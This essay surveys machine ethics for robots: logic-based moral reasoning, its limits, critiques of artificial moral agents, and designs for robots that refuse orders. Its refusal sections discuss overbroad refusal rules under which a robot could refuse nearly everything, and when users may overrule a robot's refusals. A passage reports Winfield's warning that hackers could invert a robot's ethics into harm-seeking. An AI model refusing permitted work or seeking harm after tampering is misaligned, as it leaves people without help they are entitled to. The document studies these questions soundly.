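Briggs is right that no proof about the reasoner can guarantee that the whole robot will behave well. The reasoner is still useful, because a robot with perfect eyesight but no rule about other people's property would also knock down the tower. Briggs called ethical reasoning necessary but not sufficient, and thought the remaining problems could be solved in principle.

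### Proofs and deadlines

A robot with the right facts may still run out of time to reason from them. DCEC includes first-order logic, which can make statements about all or some of the objects in a domain. A systematic search will eventually find a proof in that logic if one exists, but nobody can say in advance how long that will take, and the search may never end if there is no proof. A robot that has been searching for ten seconds therefore can't always tell whether a proof exists.

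The robot needs a rule for what to do when time runs out before it finds a proof, and choosing that rule is partly a moral decision. If it acts only on a proof that an action is permissible, it will stand still, which is a bad default for a medic beside a Marine who is bleeding to death. It will go ahead if its rule is to act unless it finds a proof that the action is forbidden.

Rensselaer's main reply was its four-layer stack, in which fast, shallow checks come first and the slower logics run only when a case seems to need them. Something has to decide which cases those are. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, face the same problem with robots that may refuse orders, because a robot that questioned every order would be slow. Their team includes Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher, who verified the Bristol robots. They sketch three solutions:

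- The designers list the kinds of task, place or person that always lead to a refusal.
- The robot starts to deliberate when it crosses some threshold, for example when an order interrupts a task or the battery is low.
- The robot examines a random sample of orders and learns from them which kinds deserve scrutiny.

Briggs's operator would easily get past the list, because "go straight" sounds harmless. The third design might learn to distrust him, but until then it would obey most of his orders without examining them.

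Another option is a weaker logic, such as answer set programming, which Wright (2018) recommends in *Rightful Machines*. Programmers write rules with exceptions, and a solver looks for consistent sets of conclusions. If there are finitely many objects and facts, there are finitely many sets to try, so the search always ends, though it can take too long. The standard version lacks DCEC's operators for belief and intention, which the robot would need to deal with a human operator who lies.

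Abandoning logic wouldn't remove the problem. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, point out that adding up the consequences of actions can also take a lot of computation, and that if engineers use approximations to save time, somebody has to check that the answers are still correct.

Engineers could also work out the decisions beforehand. In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, Scheutz thinks this might be possible in limited domains but not in an open world, where the robot will meet situations its designers never thought of. So the time limit is a serious objection to using DCEC for split-second decisions in a collapsed building, but it matters much less for planning a hospital robot's round the night before.

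### Can anyone write morality down?

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, make two objections to autonomous weapons. One concerns whether anyone can codify morality. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) gives a plain account of it, which comes to this:

1. A weapon that chooses its own targets must be able to replicate human moral judgement.
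2. Robots run on step-by-step instructions, so programmers would have to reduce that judgement to an exhaustive list of principles.
3. Nobody can do that.
4. Therefore such a weapon can't meet the requirement.

The third claim has support even among philosophers who like moral rules. John Stuart Mill wrote that nobody can write rules of conduct that need no exceptions, and Brad Hooker, who defends a morality of rules, says that deciding whether a rule applies can take sensitivity and imagination. The rule "do not humiliate a prisoner" is an example. A guard can humiliate a man by laughing at him, making him undress or refusing to use his name, but in other circumstances none of these would be humiliating.

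Selmer Bringsjord agrees that no finite set of rules written in advance can anticipate everything that happens in war, and concludes that robots need an onboard capacity for deeper reasoning. A DCEC robot also starts from a finite list of premises, but those premises can have infinitely many consequences. A few axioms of arithmetic determine the sum of any two numbers, including pairs that nobody has ever added. Similarly, a robot that can derive new conclusions isn't limited to the situations somebody has listed.

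Bringsjord's answer works for situations that the robot's vocabulary already covers. From "do not injure prisoners" and "a fall from this height injures people", the robot can derive that it mustn't push a prisoner off a roof, even if nobody thought of roofs. It can't derive that refusing to use a man's name humiliates him unless its premises connect the two. The codification objection is about connections like this one, which more reasoning doesn't supply.

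Some recent designs use less rigid rules. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) argues that yes-or-no logic is too coarse for ethically sensitive situations and uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. For example, a care robot could treat "the patient is distressed" as true to degree 0.7 and respond more gently than it would at 1, though someone still has to decide what counts as 0.7.

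*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes a machine that learns its reasons. The design adds a unit to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The unit infers the program's obligations from a learned theory of reasons, based on the work of John Horty, whose logic Rensselaer used for its 2006 hospital example. Nobody has to list every reason, and people can still inspect the ones the program has learned, which may be wrong.

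The argument's second claim is now its weakest. A language model doesn't get its moral responses from an exhaustive list of principles, and it can recognise many humiliations that nobody has written down. The objection therefore counts more against robots that run on logic alone than against moral judgement by machines in general, though using a language model means giving up the proof.

The other objection is that even a weapon that always did the right thing wouldn't do it for the right reasons. Purves and his co-authors compare it to a sociopathic soldier who is unmoved by moral reasons. Most people would not want to send him to war, even if he behaved correctly. They consider this a strong reason against autonomous weapons, but one that a large reduction in mistakes could outweigh. The objection is much weaker against a rescue robot, because a person trapped under rubble cares far more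 about being dug out than about the robot's motives.

### Whose ethics should the robot follow?

Even if programmers could write down any ethical theory, they would still have to choose one. Bringsjord said in CIO's *AI researcher says amoral robots pose a danger to humanity* that people would first have to agree on the theories behind the rules. His group's 2006 method leaves the choice to the robot's overseers.

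Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, and Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, argued in Scientific American that ethicists' disagreement about theory is a smaller problem than it looks, because machines usually work in narrow domains where most ethicists would agree about most particular cases. The Andersons would not let machines decide the cases on which ethicists disagree.

*Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Chen, Surendran and colleagues, 2022), a later study from Ronald Arkin's group, asked ordinary adults how a robot should behave when it sorts pills with an older adult and when it plays a game with a child. It also asked ethics experts to apply utilitarianism, Kantian ethics, the ethics of care and virtue ethics to the same situations. When both the older adult and the child were performing badly, the ordinary adults were wary of letting the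 robot deceive the older adult about the pills, and applying most of the theories led to the same caution. This agreement covers only one risky task, so it is modest support for the Andersons, but it shows that rival theories can lead to similar advice for a designer.

The Andersons' restriction is harder to apply in a rescue. Tolmeijer and colleagues object that deciding not to act is also a moral decision. If ethicists disagree about which of two trapped people a robot should dig out first, and nobody can reach the robot by radio, preventing it from acting leaves both people under the rubble.

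Wright would look to law and justice instead. In an online experiment with millions of participants, people generally wanted a self-driving car with failed brakes to spare the young over the old, women over men, and people of higher status over those of lower status. Wright considers these preferences largely irrelevant. She argues that even if everyone agreed on an ethical answer, the question for a machine is whether it respects people's equal rights. Following Kant, she holds that a law is just only if everyone could possibly consent to it. Kant's example of an unjust law is one that gives a hereditary class the privilege of ruling, and a rule that rescued the rich first would presumably be unjust too.

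This approach has practical advantages. Legal duties concern outward conduct, so they are usually more precise than ethical ones, and a machine can comply with them whatever its motives. Wright treats a conflict between two legal duties as a fault in the law that public institutions should correct. However, a robot may well encounter the conflict before a legislature does, and it will have to act before the law is corrected.

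The law also leaves a lot out. Tolmeijer and colleagues note that lying is legal in most contexts, but people would be outraged if a supposedly moral machine deceived them constantly. The law of war has detailed rules on how to treat prisoners but much less on which of two equally injured people to treat first. Disagreement over ethical theory is therefore a weak objection to a robot guard, whose duties are mostly legal, and a stronger one to a robot that must choose between victims. Still, a hospital or an army can adopt a rule for such choices, publish it and answer for it without settling the philosophy, as people already do for human medics.

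### How many systems have run on robots?

Tolmeijer and colleagues searched eight databases and found 49 papers that described 48 ethical machines in enough detail to implement. About a quarter of the machines used a robot, real or simulated, so at most about a dozen ran on physical robots. Only 27% processed their input automatically. For the rest, someone had to convert the situation into a suitable form by hand, which is the step that worried Briggs. Around 35% could explain their output.

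More than half of the papers had no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios. The others divided about equally between tests and formal proofs. The survey's classification includes several of the systems built for rescue and war:

| System | Type of evaluation |
|---|---|
| Bristol's 2014 rescue robot | Test |
| Vanderelst and Winfield's humanoid robots | Test |
| Dennis, Fisher and Winfield's consequence engine | Proof by model checker |
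| Rensselaer's program for double effect | Logical proof |
| Arkin's design for armed robots, as of 2007 | Example scenarios |

A test shows what a system did in particular situations, while a proof shows what follows from its premises. Only one entry in the survey had both, a system that aggregates people's judgements about self-driving cars. (The survey doesn't list Bremner and colleagues' humanoid robots, which also had both.)

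The field also had no benchmarks, few data sets and no consensus on what counted as correct output. Tolmeijer and colleagues wanted experts in each domain to compile typical cases with agreed answers, so that researchers could compare systems. Triage would be a good candidate, because researchers could check a robot's choices against the protocols doctors already have.

*Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024), a later review, found similar problems in newer work. It narrowed 605 search results to 62 relevant papers. Many of the experiments used grid worlds, simple simulations in which a program moves from square to square. In two papers, the program learned to play "vegan" Pac-Man, in which eating the ghosts is wrong. Another group's programs learned to put rubbish in a bin instead of throwing it at each other. The most realistic examples included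 simulations of electricity grids and financial markets, and the review's table of test settings has no category for physical robots.

Research teams in this area seldom used the same tests, and they generally compared their systems with ones that had no ethical component. Such a comparison can show that an ethical component changes behaviour, but not that one approach is better than another. Testing whether formal reasoning helps would require running the same robot through the same scenarios with a logical checker, with a language model alone and with a short list of fixed limits. Neither survey reports such an experiment.

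Rensselaer's group has moved on from the Navy's project. Its website lists moral dilemmas under past projects (RAIR Lab, 2023). The laboratory's current projects include a cognitive robot called PERI.2, automated planning, and the family of logics that includes DCEC.

### Should anyone build moral machines?

The philosophers Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins challenged the goal of building artificial moral agents in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (online 2018, print 2019). They examined six reasons researchers give for building such machines: they are inevitable, they will prevent harm, the public won't trust robots without them, they will prevent immoral use, they will reason better than people, and building them will teach us about human morality.

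Part of their case is the distinction between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role. Their example is Corti, software that advises a person on the risk that someone on the phone is having a heart attack. The situation is morally charged, but the person makes the final decision, so Corti doesn't need ethics of its own. The same is true of RoboScout's triage software.

*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) contains replies from eight authors who often disagreed with each other. The Andersons accepted that people should stay in charge where the ethics is unsettled. They said they had called the need for machine ethics inevitable because autonomous machines were already arriving and what they do has ethical significance. Ben Byford, who hosts a podcast on machine ethics, argued that a person can't step in quickly enough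 in domains such as driving. Adam Poulsen wanted explicit ethics in care robots, which have to adapt to each patient's values, but not in surgical robots, where changing plans for ethical reasons could injure the patient.

The philosopher Fabio Fossa gave the best answer to the distinction. He argues that if a task requires moral judgement when a person does it, then giving the whole task to an autonomous machine also gives it the moral role, whether or not the designers meant to. Corti avoids this only because its designers automated part of the task. In practice, designers must therefore decide how much to automate, and the critics are right that designers often have a choice.

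Scheutz thinks they have less choice than that, because ordinary robots will run into moral problems anyway. A robot vacuum cleaner that starts up with a cat on top may frighten it into a bad jump. A warehouse robot with a safety feature that stops it suddenly to avoid a running worker may cause the worker to crash into it. He also describes a self-driving car that can avoid a boy chasing a ball only by hitting a parked car with somebody inside.

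He then goes through the obvious repairs, starting with a list of forbidden actions like the one his group had added to its own robot software, DIARC:

1. The robot checks each action against the list and does nothing if it finds a match. But doing nothing may also be wrong.
2. The designers add "do nothing" to the list, and the robot picks the best action that is still allowed. But every action may be on the list.
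3. In that case the robot picks the action with the highest utility, its numerical score for how good an outcome is. But the score may reflect battery life and not harm to people.
4. The designers add moral costs to the score. But now a large enough saving in energy could justify leaving a wounded man to wait for an ambulance instead of carrying him to hospital.

This is a good argument against patching a robot's software one case at a time, but it doesn't show that explicit moral reasoning would do better. Some of his examples don't need such reasoning. In the cat example, making the vacuum cleaner start slowly is a better solution than giving it a moral theory.

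Tolmeijer and colleagues say that very hard moral choices are extremely rare in ordinary life, and that designers can limit machines to mundane settings. This is compatible with Scheutz's view. If a robot faced a true dilemma only once in a million hours of work, a fleet of 500,000 robots working eight hours a day would still face four a day on average.

Winfield has become more doubtful about using such machines. In his reply to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, he defended them as a scientific experiment on whether a computer can model moral behaviour, but remained sceptical about using them in the real world. He had explained on Robohub the year before that this was because his robot and an aggressive one need the same machinery and differ only in the sign of a single value. A dishonest manufacturer could exploit this, a user or technician could choose bad settings, or a hacker could turn a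 whole fleet of driverless cars into weapons. Encryption would help, as would designing robots to disable their ethical functions when they can't confirm their rules with a secure server, but he didn't think either would stop a determined attacker.

Winfield acknowledged that hackers can attack ordinary robots too, but he thought ethical ones were especially vulnerable because a small number of rules control so much of their behaviour. That is true of a robot that ranks all its actions by their effect on people, since reversing the ranking makes it seek out harm. It is less true of a component that can only block actions, like Arkin's governor. Disabling the governor is dangerous if the robot is armed, but the governor itself never chooses a target. Winfield's argument is therefore a reason to prefer a veto where that is enough, but a rescue robot also has to decide to go and help.

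Bringsjord draws the opposite conclusion from the same danger. In their 2019 lecture, Bringsjord and Giancola expressed the danger as a formula: an agent that is powerful, autonomous and intelligent is dangerous. On this view, leaving ethics out of such a robot does not make it any safer.

### Robots that refuse orders

Scheutz's laboratory at Tufts has worked on a less ambitious use of moral reasoning, letting a robot refuse orders. He described this work in the Scientific American article *Why Robots Need to Be Able to Say "No"*. A child might tell a robot to throw a ball out of a window, or someone might tell a kitchen robot to pick up a knife and walk forward while a chef stands in front of it. The laboratory's robots make simple inferences about what would happen if they obeyed, and reject orders that would violate one of their principles. Their general rule is that a robot is *allowed*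 not to perform an action that could cause harm.

The rule is too broad because almost any action could cause harm, so a robot that took it literally could refuse nearly everything. It is also too weak because it permits the robot to refuse but doesn't require it to, so a robot that walked into the chef would not have broken the rule. Scheutz says separately that robots should never perform illegal actions, which would cover the chef case. He also admits that his programs are a long way from handling the examples in his essay.

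Briggs and Scheutz have a more detailed procedure. As Slavkovik and colleagues summarise it, the robot asks five questions before it accepts an order:

1. Does it know how to do this?
2. Is it physically able to do it?
3. Can it do it right now, given its other goals?
4. Does its social role oblige it to do it?
5. Would doing it violate any norm?

The order to walk forward with the knife passes the first four questions and fails the fifth, if the robot predicts where the blade will go. Usefully, each question yields a different explanation. An operator who hears "I don't know how" can teach the robot, while one who hears "that would stab the chef" knows to check what is in front of it. Explanations also seem to affect whether people accept a refusal. In earlier experiments with mixed teams, Scheutz and a colleague found that people accepted a robot's disobedience when it served the team's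 goal, as long as the robot justified it.

Slavkovik and colleagues go further and say that a robot should always give its reasons when it refuses. They also want people to be able to overrule some refusals, because robots make mistakes too.

| Robot's reason for refusing | Can the user overrule it? |
|---|---|
| It can't do what the user asks. | No |
| It would endanger the user. | Yes |
| It would endanger other people or the surroundings. | No |
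| It would damage the robot. | In an emergency |
| It would be unethical, antisocial or illegal. | Yes |
| The robot has something more important to do, or the task is another robot's job. | In an emergency |

The second and third rows rest on the idea that users can accept a risk to themselves but not on behalf of a bystander. One of the paper's examples doesn't fit. A blind man at a crossing tells his robot guide dog to go, but a driver is running the red light. Slavkovik and colleagues say that he should have no choice, yet under the table's rules he can overrule the robot because the danger is to him. Perhaps the difference is that he doesn't know about the car, and nobody can accept a risk they don't know about. If so, the table would need to require that the user understand the danger first.

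The fifth row is the most questionable. A user who wants to overrule a refusal on moral or legal grounds has to discuss it with the robot, understand which norm he is breaking and accept liability. That makes sense for a passenger who orders a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn to reach a hospital, but it works badly for a robot that guards prisoners. If an officer ordered the robot to beat a prisoner, the third row would rule out any override. But if he ordered it to film the prisoners for public ridicule, which the Third Geneva Convention forbids, nobody would be in physical danger, so he could insist and accept liability, even though the prisoners never agreed to be filmed.
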